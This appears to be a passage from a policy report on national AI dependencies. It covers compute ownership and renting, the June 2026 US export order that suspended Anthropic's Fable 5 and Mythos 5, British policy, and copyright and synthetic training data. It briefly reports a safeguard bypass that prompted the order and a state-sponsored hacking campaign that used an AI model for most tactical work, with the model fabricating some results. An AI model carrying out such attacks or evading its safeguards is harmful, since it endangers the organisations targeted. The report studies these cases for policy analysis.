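The same paper uses a financial model to show that the wait matters more than the price. For a 100-megawatt American data centre worth about $10 billion over its life, a year's delay costs about $550 million, while doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million. Power costs less than 5% of annual revenue in the model's main scenario, but a data centre earns nothing without it. Akimitsu's argument about cheap but indispensable inputs therefore applies to electricity too.

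Electricity meets only part of the working test. It is essential, a large user can't replace a grid connection quickly, and supply is concentrated because one company often runs the grid in a region. But the country's own regulators oversee that company, and a foreign government can't normally lengthen the queue for connections. The queue is therefore not a strategic dependency, which by definition involves an outside supplier or state. Imported fuel or transformers might be, and a government should test them separately.

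Government still has to address the queue for grid connections, because a buyer can't change the connection rules. Phillips-Robins and colleagues recommend faster reviews, and earlier connections for sites that can reduce their demand when the grid is strained. They advise against energy subsidies because the industry is so profitable. For small users, electricity is usually a matter for the individual project. Abilene's figures imply about two kilowatts per chip, so the ministry's 4,000 accelerators would need roughly eight megawatts, which it could probably find in an existing data centre.

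Long queues for grid connections can also make a country dependent on foreign compute. Some data centre developers are reportedly choosing Belgium over Germany because Germany's grid is congested. If enough of them do, German users will have to rent compute from abroad that could have been supplied at home.

### Ownership, location, control and resilience

Governments often call a data centre sovereign because it is on their soil. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, prefers the term "partial sovereignty". It asks why a state wants its own AI and which layers, from chips to applications, the state builds itself. In its case studies, India develops its own language models but relies on American chips and cloud companies. France wants independence from both American and Chinese technology but works with the American chip company Nvidia.

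*Is AI sovereignty possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution report, concludes that almost no country can control every layer. It recommends "managed interdependence", in which a government maps its dependencies layer by layer, chooses the ones it can realistically reduce, uses several suppliers, and buys systems that let it move its work elsewhere. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and TSMC donate to Brookings and would all lose sales if countries became self-sufficient. Brookings says that donations don't influence its findings. CNAS's project data also point to the report's conclusion, since Nvidia supplies the processors for 45% of the infrastructure projects in the CNAS index.

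*Visions of Sovereign AI* (Mulani, 2026) distinguishes autonomy, or control over AI capabilities, from resilience, the ability to keep those capabilities going through a shock. Together, these frameworks suggest four questions about any cluster: who owns it, where it is, who can stop it, and how long it would keep working after a cut-off.

Abu Dhabi's cloud runs on chips in the emirate, and a government department leads the project. Oracle, an American company, operates the service, and Nvidia supplies the processors. Government data stays in the emirate, but Oracle, and the US government through export law, have considerable power over the service. The cloud's resilience also depends on the region's security. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the price of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold after fighting with Iran began, to $5 million for $100 million of cover.

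### Buying, sharing or renting

For most users, renting is the cheapest choice. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and urges governments to weigh the cost of domestic data centres. Suppose 4,000 accelerators cost $240 million over five years, including the building and power. Each accelerator then costs about $1.37 per hour of use if it runs all the time, and about $4.57 if it is busy only 30% of the time. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, buying is cheaper only if the accelerators are busy at least 46% of the time.

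The calculation leaves out the risk of a cut-off. If exports stop, a country that owns its accelerators can keep using them until they wear out, whereas a country that rents could lose all its rented compute in a day. Customers lost access to Anthropic's models almost that quickly in June 2026. Ownership is therefore worth paying for when a service has to keep running, such as a defence warning system or a hospital network.

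National compute makes much less sense as a way to catch up with the leaders. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training a leading model multiplies by 2 to 3.5 each year. At those rates, a fixed budget that could train a leading model today would cover between an eighth and about a fortieth of the cost in three years. Tanner and colleagues warn that national systems may end up duplicated or underused. CNAS also notes that buying chips to escape an American cloud company still leaves the buyer dependent on an American chip designer.

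Several middle powers could share a cluster that none of them could afford alone. Phillips-Robins and colleagues want democracies, including the United States, to pool their sites, power, capital and supply chains. They argue that even the United States can't build all the infrastructure it needs. If they are right, allies have some bargaining power, but a coalition centred on the United States would still depend on US permission.

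The EU's experience suggests that sharing is also slow. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in its planned AI "gigafactories", as the first chips were arriving at Abilene. A year later the Commission had not issued the formal call for proposals, and no one had started building a gigafactory.

Woodward and Rogoyski recommend a mix of measures that fits these costs and risks better than any single choice. Countries would own enough compute to run models for essential services, keep open-weight models (whose files anyone can download) as a fallback, and pool larger facilities with their neighbours. They would also negotiate guaranteed access to frontier models, which only governments can do. Woodward and Rogoyski doubt that allies will ever fully trust such guarantees. Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe spent billions on its own satellite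 navigation system, Galileo, because Washington could deny it GPS in a crisis.

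## The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

Europe had years to build Galileo, but a real cut-off of frontier models came before most countries had any alternative. On 12 June 2026, an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic, an American AI developer, to disable its two most capable models for all customers worldwide. The more widely used model stayed off for 18 days.

### From the order to the restoration

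Anthropic had released the models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, three days earlier. Both run on the same underlying system. Fable 5 has strong safeguards against misuse and was released for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. According to the Miami Herald, a person close to the company said the US government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release.

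Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that Anthropic now needed a licence to supply either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the shutdown the same day. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it ended access for Americans too. Its older models stayed available.

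The reported trigger was a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards, found by researchers at Amazon. Officials feared it would expose the model's cyberattack abilities. IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Anthropic considered the finding minor, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes tests in which several less capable models, including one anyone can download, identified the same software flaws. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts also asked the White House to lift the restrictions.

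On 26 June, Commerce exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The partners that regained access were American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure. Commerce withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained a new filter. The filter blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless requests more often. Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) describes the settlement as a fragile truce.

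### Is using a model an export?

Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately impose a licence requirement on certain exports by a single company, effective immediately. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that such letters are fairly routine for chip sales to China, but that this one's breadth was unprecedented.

The letter cited two provisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Commerce's regulations allow it to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's lawyers know of no earlier case in which these grounds supported a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

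They also doubted whether using a model counts as an export. When a user in Toronto sends a model a question and receives an answer, the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, stay on the developer's servers. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce had said that remote use of software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. The AI Diffusion Framework would have controlled the weights of the most advanced models, but not access to the models. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, therefore calls the June order the first enforcement of export controls against access to an AI model.

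Commerce could argue that access gives away technology indirectly, because a rival developer can send a model a huge number of questions and train its own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds this argument unconvincing. The rule on releasing technology to foreigners inside the United States already exempts the finished, machine-readable version of a program, even though engineers can sometimes recover the source code from it. Rozenshtein suggests that some answers might be controlled technology if they contain information needed to develop a controlled item. But the letter named the models, not particular kinds of answer.

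In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This also suggests that existing law did not clearly give Commerce that power.

An American customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the withdrawal was based on a new evaluation of the models' risks, in an announcement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He did not concede that access to the models falls outside export law, so a later order could rest on the same claim.

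### Contracts and resellers

Customers had no contractual remedy, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. A contract can't oblige a supplier to break the law, as in the example of the invented ministry's undelivered accelerators. Ordinary continuity plans assume that a supplier has had a failure and is trying to recover, but Anthropic's systems were working and no engineer could fix the problem.

Buying through a cloud company gave no protection either. The legal duty fell on Anthropic as the source of the models, so customers of Amazon, Google and Microsoft lost access at the same time as everyone else. A hospital with accounts at all three would still have depended on Anthropic for the models. Cloud customers also waited longer for the models to return, because Anthropic restored its own services first.

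A contract with another developer would have helped, because OpenAI's models stayed online. Anthropic's older models did too, and the order covered products that had been on sale for three days. Woodward and Rogoyski report that some businesses had already built the models into their work and had to stop mid-task. Most businesses could presumably go back to whatever they had used the week before. The outage is therefore much better evidence of how fast a government can cut off a model than of how much harm a long cut-off would do.

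### Frontier models as part of national defence

Woodward and Rogoyski, both at the University of Surrey, argue that such a cut-off threatens national security because frontier models are becoming part of cyber defence. Attackers already use these models too. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations by a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Anthropic's own model for an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded, and the operators had to check the model's results because it fabricated some of them.

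Such models have improved quickly. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company's network, and that a full attempt cost about £65. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress.

Defenders can use similar abilities to find weaknesses first. Google's Big Sleep, for example, found a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, and the developers fixed it before attackers could use it.

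An export order affects defenders more than attackers. A ministry or power company loses the model on the day of the order. Criminals and hostile states may keep similar abilities, because they can remove the safeguards from an open-weight model or misuse an ordinary commercial account. A country could then face attackers with near-frontier models while its own defenders had weaker ones.

This argument is stronger as a forecast than as a description of 2026. Much of the evidence on attacks comes from one company's reports about the misuse of its own product. Most successful intrusions still exploit neglected basics, such as default passwords and outdated software. Woodward and Rogoyski accept that, for a country with little money, a pound spent on these basics almost certainly buys more protection today than a pound spent on training models. They also considered whether AI's hacking abilities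 might level off, which now looks less likely. Constantin (2026) reports in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’* that two OpenAI tools beat the hardest hacking test of Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in five hours.

### A remedy in layers

The table below lists the mix of measures that Woodward and Rogoyski recommend. The costs are their rough estimates, and the last column applies each measure to the June outage. Inference means running a trained model.

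| Layer | What it involves | Indicative cost | Likely effect in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access guarantees | Published criteria, advance consultation and exemptions for allies | No estimate | Could have spared allies, if Washington had kept its word |
| Local inference | Computers under national control for government and essential services | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars | Would have kept services running on models held at home |
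| Open-weight models | Stored model files, adapted to national needs | Under $10 million per adapted model | Would have supplied a weaker substitute |
| Pooled regional capacity | Computing centres shared with neighbours | No estimate | Would have given small states more room for local inference |
| Talent and testing | Staff who can judge, adapt and run models | Tens of millions of dollars a year | Would have made a quick switch possible |

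An exemption on 26 June restored Mythos 5 to American operators of critical infrastructure, but on 30 June Anthropic was still working with the government to widen access to international partners. A guarantee for allies would have needed to put their power grids and emergency cyber teams in the earlier group. This would have been a modest request, and more realistic than asking for a promise never to restrict a model.

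Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that individual organisations have at least two independent suppliers, preferably under different governments, plus an open-weight fallback that staff regularly practise switching to. The preference for different governments is hard to satisfy because nearly all the leading models come from the United States or China, and few Western ministries would send intelligence reports to a service run by a Chinese company. They might accept a Chinese model they could download and run on their own machines, although they would still have to trust its training.

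### How good is the open-weight fallback?

Two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, then the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity tests. AISI and its American counterpart tested it together and published the results on 23 July 2026. Woodward and Rogoyski give these figures:

| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Known software flaws exploited to the most serious level | 0 of 41 | about 20 of 41 |
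| Average progress through a simulated 32-step network attack | step 17 | step 28.5 |
| Attempts that completed the whole attack | 1 in 10 | 6 or 7 in 10 |

The gap is large for a national cyber agency that needs the strongest abilities available. It is probably smaller for other customers, because the testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their full ability. Much defensive work, such as sorting alerts and reviewing code, doesn't need a frontier model.

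Keeping a copy of Kimi K3 is cheap. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, so assuming one byte per parameter, its files would take up 2.8 terabytes and fit on one ordinary hard drive. Running the model is harder, since Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked accelerators. At the $30,000 each assumed earlier, they would cost about $1.9 million, not including the building and electricity. The invented ministry's 1,500 accelerators could run 23 copies, but a small hospital would need a shared national service.

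The fallback also carries political risk. In July 2026, reports that Washington might restrict access to Chinese open-weight models prompted objections from 179 technology founders and companies. Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and others published a joint defence of open models, while OpenAI and Anthropic argued the opposite to officials. Beijing could also stop its companies from releasing their best future models. Neither government can easily delete a model that a ministry has already stored, so Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep copies at home rather than rely on a download site or a hosted service. However, a stored model would fall further behind with each new generation of closed models.

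### Was June an exception?

The short outage is the best argument against treating access to frontier models as a strategic dependency. The Productivity Commission asks whether users could manage for six months. This outage lasted 18 days, and most users of Fable 5 could have managed with another model, but only because the order applied to one company. A similar order covering every American developer would have left foreign customers with Chinese services and whatever open-weight models they could run.

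In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis objects to Europeans calling the order a "kill switch" against allies and thinks it may have reflected a genuine, if possibly misjudged, security concern. The facts mostly support him. The order did not single out Europe, and American customers also lost the models, so it doesn't fit the definition of weaponization, which requires an intent to coerce. But it meets the test's condition that a state's decision can cut off supply, because a hospital loses the service whatever the motive. The French president warned that European governments could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

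Commercial interest should restrain Washington somewhat, because American developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad. Yet it did not prevent the June order, which CEPA, a Washington think tank, says hurt cyber defenders and helped Chinese competitors. Woodward and Rogoyski expect governments to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works.

Later restrictions were less visible. On the day of the partial exemption, another developer limited its new models to a small group of partners at the US government's request. Anthropic promised the government more access to new models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) questions how voluntary such reviews are after an export order. In September, the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had not offered AISI access to its newest model, Mythos 5.1. Dacombe (2026), in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power*, says that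 officials suspected the US government of being involved in such decisions. A developer can withhold a new model from a country without a government order, and because no existing service stops, there is no outage to report.

### The British debate

Britain has strong AI research and the public testing institute that other governments would like to have, but no frontier developer of its own. DeepMind is based in London but belongs to Google's parent company. In a written answer in February 2026, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government's approach was to ensure access to the best global models while safeguarding national interests. During the outage, a minister told the House of Lords that the government was in touch with Washington and monitoring the situation.

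After the outage, a government witness told a UK parliamentary committee that Britain was "not trying to spend a huge amount of public money" on a frontier language model. The witness said it would concentrate instead on areas where it is strong, such as computer vision and drug discovery.

The cost and power needed to train leading models support that choice. Woodward and Rogoyski cite projections of $1–3 billion to train a single leading model in late 2027, while the British government's Sovereign AI Unit has £500 million to invest in a range of companies. Isambard-AI, the country's main public AI supercomputer, draws about 5 megawatts, while a leading training cluster needs roughly 130 to 180. Chatham House's *What the UK government should do on AI and tech policy* (2026) goes further and argues that Britain's gains from AI will depend less on which models it can access than on electricity,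 factories and laboratories.

The Council for Science and Technology, which advises the government on science, wanted ministers to do more. In a letter sent in July and published in October, it warned that Britain could become a "high-value AI customer" with little influence over the technology. Koopman (2026) reports in *AI minister warned UK risks becoming 'high-value AI customer'* that the council asked ministers to decide where dependence is acceptable and to test British models in healthcare and national security. It also suggested that they consider an open-source British model, which the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for AI, had proposed.

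A national model could be a useful fallback without matching the frontier, which narrows this disagreement. The British company Cosine is already training one for writing software, called Lumen Sovereign. City AM's *Britain’s first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing* reports that customers will be able to run it entirely on their own systems, and its backers include BT, HSBC and BAE Systems. Compared with a downloaded Chinese model, a British one would have a known origin and would be safe from American restrictions on Chinese software. The government could judge whether those advantages justify the cost by testing both models on the same public-sector tasks, which is close to what the council recommended.

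None of these models would replace access to the frontier, and dependence on that access may already be affecting British law. On 6 December 2026 Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a law to regulate frontier AI, concerned that Britain might then have "lost access to the frontier models". Constantin adds that officials feared a new regulator could lead AISI to lose its early access to American tools. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagrees, saying that Parliament can still set terms for AI sold in Britain. This concern can influence ministers even if no American official has made a threat. A short outage does not reveal this effect of dependence, and a stored open-weight model would reduce it only partly.

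### When the state distrusts its supplier

Before the June order, Anthropic and the US government were already in a dispute over the government's own dependence on the company. The Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in classified work. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and the government refused to accept any restrictions. In February 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. EFF, a digital rights group, sees the designation as punishment, not a response to a real security concern.

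The courts have disagreed with each other. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. HSF Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

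Whatever the Pentagon's motives, the risk it described exists for any customer. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can update it, add filters or change the rules for its use. When Fable 5 returned in July, for instance, it blocked more requests than before and passed them to an older model. A military planner would want to know about such a change in advance.

For the Pentagon, this is probably a project-level problem. Other American developers sell comparable models, all are subject to American law, and a large buyer can negotiate over updates and control. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 tells national security agencies to use models from diverse suppliers and to keep operational control of their systems. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that they recommend the same measures to countries that depend on the United States. A ministry in another country can also negotiate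 with the developer, but it has no comparable way to deal with the developer's government.

### Who saw it coming

Several people had warned of the general danger. In November 2025, the Bennett School's *Navigating AI Sovereignty* observed that Britain's partnerships with technology companies gave it access to advanced AI without building its own capacity. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked the government about a national frontier laboratory, and the US House of Representatives voted to extend export controls to remote access. The Diffusion Framework had already treated model weights as subject to control, and is-informed letters had stopped chip sales overnight.

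Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had himself written an essay calling for the government to have the power to block dangerous models. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* dates the essay to two days before the order. But he also wanted independent testing and protection against arbitrary decisions, and the order came with no published criteria.

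Its form was much harder to predict. The Trump administration had promoted exports of American AI and abandoned the Diffusion Framework as a burden on innovation. Ten days before the letter, it had set up a voluntary process for reviewing new models. An analyst who expected a cut-off would probably have imagined a ban aimed at China or a threat during a trade dispute, not a worldwide licence requirement for a product that officials had reportedly approved. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, attributes the blunt response to the lack of a standard American process for judging such risks.

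Governments discuss frontier models constantly in their AI strategies, so they had not overlooked this input as they had overlooked chipmaking gases. But they planned more for obtaining the models than for losing them. A planner in May 2026 could not have known when or why a model would be withdrawn, but could have added a simple scenario to the national risk register in which an American order removes a leading model within hours, for an unknown period. That entry would have been enough to justify storing an open-weight model and practising the switch to it.

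## Training data as a legal and national dependency

A country that trained its own model instead of storing a foreign one would need data as well as chips, but the two run short in different ways.

Unlike accelerators, datasets don't wear out and can be copied, so a thousand developers can train on the same one at once. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At four bytes per token, a training set of 15 trillion tokens would take up 60 terabytes and fit on three large hard drives. A developer could use the same copy to help train next year's larger model, but would need more accelerators. If a data supplier cuts off a developer, the developer keeps the data it already has but gets no newer data from that supplier.

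Training data carries a legal risk that chips don't. A court can order a developer to destroy copies it made unlawfully, so the developer can lose data long after acquiring it.

Data also seem to come from more suppliers than computing hardware does. Cen and colleagues used publicly reported links between companies to calculate an HHI, a measure of concentration from 0 to 1, for each part of the AI industry. Data scored 0.026, equivalent to about 38 equal-sized companies, and computing hardware scored 0.054, equivalent to about 18. The calculation gives small and large deals the same weight, and they expect that revenue figures would show more concentration. It also doesn't measure whether one company's data could replace another's.

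### Six kinds of data

A newspaper archive can't replace a hospital's scans, so the question of who controls access has a different answer for each kind of data.

| Kind of data | Who controls access | What one project can do | What may need a government |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public web text | Website and copyright owners | Download existing collections | Permission to copy on a huge scale |
| Licensed archives | Publishers, image libraries, online platforms | Buy a licence | Usually nothing |
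| Health and other state-held records | Hospitals, agencies, privacy regulators | Apply for access | Access rules, agreements with other countries |
| Text in small languages | Broadcasters, publishers, national libraries | Commission new text | Opening of national archives |
| Expert-written examples | Experts and the firms that recruit them | Hire experts | Usually nothing |
| Military operational data | Armed forces and their allies | Use its own service's data | Sharing agreements with allies |

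Web text is the easiest training data to obtain. The UK government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes Common Crawl, a public collection of billions of web pages. It also describes the Pile, which combined many collections, including a set of pirated books called Books3. Books3 is no longer available, but developers had already trained on it, and its use has come up in several American lawsuits.

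When an archive has a single owner, AI companies can negotiate access by contract. According to press reports collected by Cen and colleagues, Reddit's agreement with OpenAI is worth an estimated $70 million, and its agreements with OpenAI and Google expire in 2027. If Reddit and OpenAI can't agree on a new price, OpenAI's existing models will keep what they learned from Reddit, but its future models will be trained without the newer posts. This would hurt OpenAI's business but would hardly affect the country as a whole.

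Health records are harder to replace. A hospital can train a model on its own scans if privacy law allows it, and an outside developer may be able to work inside the hospital's systems without removing any records. Rare diseases are a problem even with full access to the country's records. In a country of 5 million people, a disease that affects one person in 100,000 has about 50 patients, which is too few to train most diagnostic models. The country would need records from other countries, and only governments can agree on common rules for sharing them.

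Military data can create a dependency on an ally. The hypothetical ministry owns its satellite images and intercepted radio traffic, so no foreign supplier can withhold them. But if it has rarely recorded a certain enemy radar, it must ask an ally that has. The recordings aren't for sale, and the ally can stop sharing, as the United States did when it suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week in March 2025. The ministry would keep the recordings it already had, but they would become less useful as the enemy changed its equipment.

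### Is it illegal to train a frontier model in Britain?

At the Labour Party's conference in September 2026, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, argued that Britain had already effectively banned superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). One of his reasons was copyright. *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety* (Breese, 2026) quotes him as saying that it is "currently illegal to develop a frontier large language model" of the usual design.

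Under the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988, anyone who copies a protected work in Britain needs the owner's permission unless an exception applies. A developer makes copies when it assembles a dataset, downloads it and prepares it for training. The UK government identifies two exceptions that developers have cited, one for certain temporary copies and one for data analysis in non-commercial research. Both have conditions that a company building a product would struggle to meet. *A masterclass in can-kicking* (2026), by the law firm Simmons & Simmons, confirms that copying for commercial training still requires a licence.

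A British company therefore can't lawfully copy most of the web at home without permission, but it can train on material it owns or has licensed. John Buyers, a lawyer at the firm CMS, told Breese that Narayan was "overstating the position under English law". Buyers thinks the minister meant that the rights to such large datasets are difficult and expensive to get. A developer that copies without permission is also more likely to be sued by the owners than prosecuted.

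Copyright law applies where the copying takes place, so developers can also avoid a country's law by training elsewhere. Large AI companies told the UK government that they train their main models abroad, usually in the United States. The picture agency Getty Images sued the developer Stability AI in London but dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain. The High Court then rejected a further claim because the finished model did not contain copies of Getty's pictures. That decision was under appeal in March 2026. If it stands, a British company could train a model abroad and bring it into Britain, provided the model had not memorised protected works.

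Moving abroad is easier for a large company than for a small one. Many British start-ups adapt an existing foreign model with specialised text, such as legal or medical documents. The UK government thinks these companies are less likely to be able to do that work abroad. Copyright law may therefore restrict them more than it restricts the frontier developers Narayan was talking about.

### Why a single project can't solve the copyright problem

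A developer can buy one archive, but it can't negotiate with everyone who has written a web page. If a training set contained works by 10 million owners and each negotiation took $100 of staff time, the developer would spend $1 billion before paying any license fees. Many owners would also be impossible to trace. Openly licensed collections avoid this cost, but they are much smaller than the web.

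A legislature can replace those negotiations with one rule, and several have done so or considered it. The UK government compares the main approaches:

- Japan and Singapore have exceptions that can cover commercial training, with conditions.
- The EU also has a general exception, but owners can opt out of it in a form that machines can read.
- An Indian working paper proposed a compulsory licence, under which developers could use any work they had lawfully accessed and would pay into a central fund.
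- Australia decided in October 2025 not to introduce an exception.

Britain had planned an approach similar to the EU's. Most of the 11,520 responses to its consultation came from copyright owners and the creative industries, and most respondents rejected the plan. In March 2026 the government said it no longer preferred this option and would gather more evidence. Its *Copyright and artificial intelligence impact assessment* describes the economic effect of the current law as uncertain and "potentially limiting growth".

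According to HSF Kramer's *UK Government report on copyright and AI concludes more evidence is needed*, the House of Lords rejected a commercial copyright exception, which would remove the need for licences, and wanted Britain to favour models that comply with copyright by design. Authors and publishers argue that an exception would let developers take their work without payment and then compete with them. They also point out that companies already buy licences, which would be harder to sell if copying were free.

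Changing copyright law would not be enough to produce a British frontier model. Narayan's other reason was that the country lacks the electricity and data centres, and the amount of power that leading training clusters need supports his point. Like the queue for grid connections, copyright law is something no single buyer can change, but Parliament can change it without another state's agreement. By the working test, it is therefore not a strategic dependency in itself. It adds to one when developers train abroad and British users then rely on their models.

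### American law is less settled than it looks

American developers rely on fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. Courts weigh the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant used, and the effect on the work's market. A developer finds out for certain whether the defence covers its copying only when somebody sues.

In June 2025, two federal judges in California ruled on AI companies' use of books. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (Williams, 2026) reports that both found fair use, although one warned that such copying would often be illegal. EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records* explains that each ruling depended on the facts of its case. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge considered the training separately from Anthropic's storage of pirated books in a central library.

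Anthropic settled the claims over the pirated books for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and the court gave final approval in July 2026. *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist* (Mills, 2026) calls the settlement a benchmark for developers that train on unlicensed material, but the settlement is a better guide to the cost of piracy, because the claims concerned how Anthropic had obtained the books. A company that had bought and scanned them would have been in a different legal position.

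On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had built a legal search tool to compete with Thomson Reuters's Westlaw. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, which are short summaries of the points of law in a judgment. A contractor for ROSS used thousands of them to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and passages that answered it well or badly. The lower court found that 2,243 headnotes had been copied so closely that no reasonable jury could deny it.

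In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the appeals court that ROSS's copying of the headnotes was not fair use. ROSS had used them for a purpose very similar to their owner's and meant to compete directly with that owner. Montgomery-Reeves notes that ROSS's tool was not generative AI, since it returned passages from existing judgments without generating new text. Mills takes the ruling to mean that training is not fair use wherever a market for licences exists or is emerging, which goes further than the court's own summary of its reasons. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that lawyers expect the parties in other AI cases to test how far the reasoning extends.

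More than 70 copyright cases against AI companies had reportedly begun in American courts by March 2026. American developers have an advantage over British ones mainly because they can train on copyrighted work first and defend it in court later, if they can afford to lose. Other countries share some of the legal risk. If American courts required licences for most training, hospitals abroad that rent American models might pay more for them, even if their own countries' laws had not changed.

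### Whether data limits progress

Copyright would matter less if developers needed less human writing. *When Data Is Scarce* (2026) describes high-quality text as exhausted and large-model training as short of data. It also studies a remedy, in which a model uses only some of its internal connections and so learns more from repeated text.

Another remedy is synthetic data, which is text written by a model. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, tested a common form of it, in which a model rewrites existing documents as tutorials, tables, mathematical explanations or lists of questions and answers. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of web text. At each model size, they trained a model on that text, had it rewrite the text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the original and the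 rewrites. The new model predicted unseen text better than the best model trained on the original text alone, at every size up to 3 billion parameters.

Part of the gain comes from less repetition. A developer with little text has to use it many times, and the benefit declines. Roberts and colleagues model the harm as

penalty = P × (1 − R)ˢ × ((1 − R) × D ÷ T − 1)

D is the number of tokens in the training run, T is the stock of original text, and R is the share of the run that consists of rewrites. P and s are constants that the researchers estimated from their experiments. The penalty is zero until the developer has used all the original text once.

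Suppose a small language has 500 million tokens of usable text and a developer wants a training run of 5 billion tokens. Without rewrites, the model trains on all the text ten times, and the last bracket equals 9. If rewrites make up 60% of the run, the model trains on the original text four times, and the bracket falls to 3. Another part of the formula adds a penalty when the training text differs too much from what people write, so more rewriting isn't always better.

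Roberts and colleagues used English text in their experiment, and a model that barely knows a small language may rewrite text in it badly. Rewriting also can't supply a medical term or local custom that is missing from both the original text and the model's training data. National libraries and broadcasters hold text and recordings that could supply these, and opening those archives would probably help more than any amount of rewriting. The results also may not hold for frontier models, since a training set of 15 trillion tokens is 3,000 times larger than the one in the experiment.

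In a different set of runs, with plenty of web text, Roberts and colleagues used an outside model to do the rewriting. For mathematics and programming, the best share of rewrites reached 100% within the range they tested. They think this is because the outside model had learned from better text in these subjects than their own collection contained. A developer can therefore get some of the benefit of data it lacks by using a model trained on that data. But the developer then depends on the model's owner, who can restrict such use or withdraw the model. Synthetic data may make a country less dependent on archives but more dependent on foreign models.

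There is a shortage of web text, but it has not stopped frontier models from improving. Developers have also moved much of their spending to a kind of data that is not available on the web.

### Paying experts to write examples

A computer can check whether a program runs, but not whether a financial analysis is good, so AI companies pay professionals to write down what good work looks like. Ifeng's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) describes a project in which several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Each task took hours. Developers can use these lists to grade a model's answers during training.

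One project can often afford this. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that recruiters advertise $400 an hour for attorneys. At that rate, if a justice ministry wanted 1,000 examples that took three hours each, the lawyers would cost $1.2 million. Mercor, one of the largest recruiters, pays about two thirds of its revenue to its contractors, so on similar terms the ministry's total bill would be about $1.8 million. That is less than a sixth of the cost of the most expensive remedy in the US defence guidebook.

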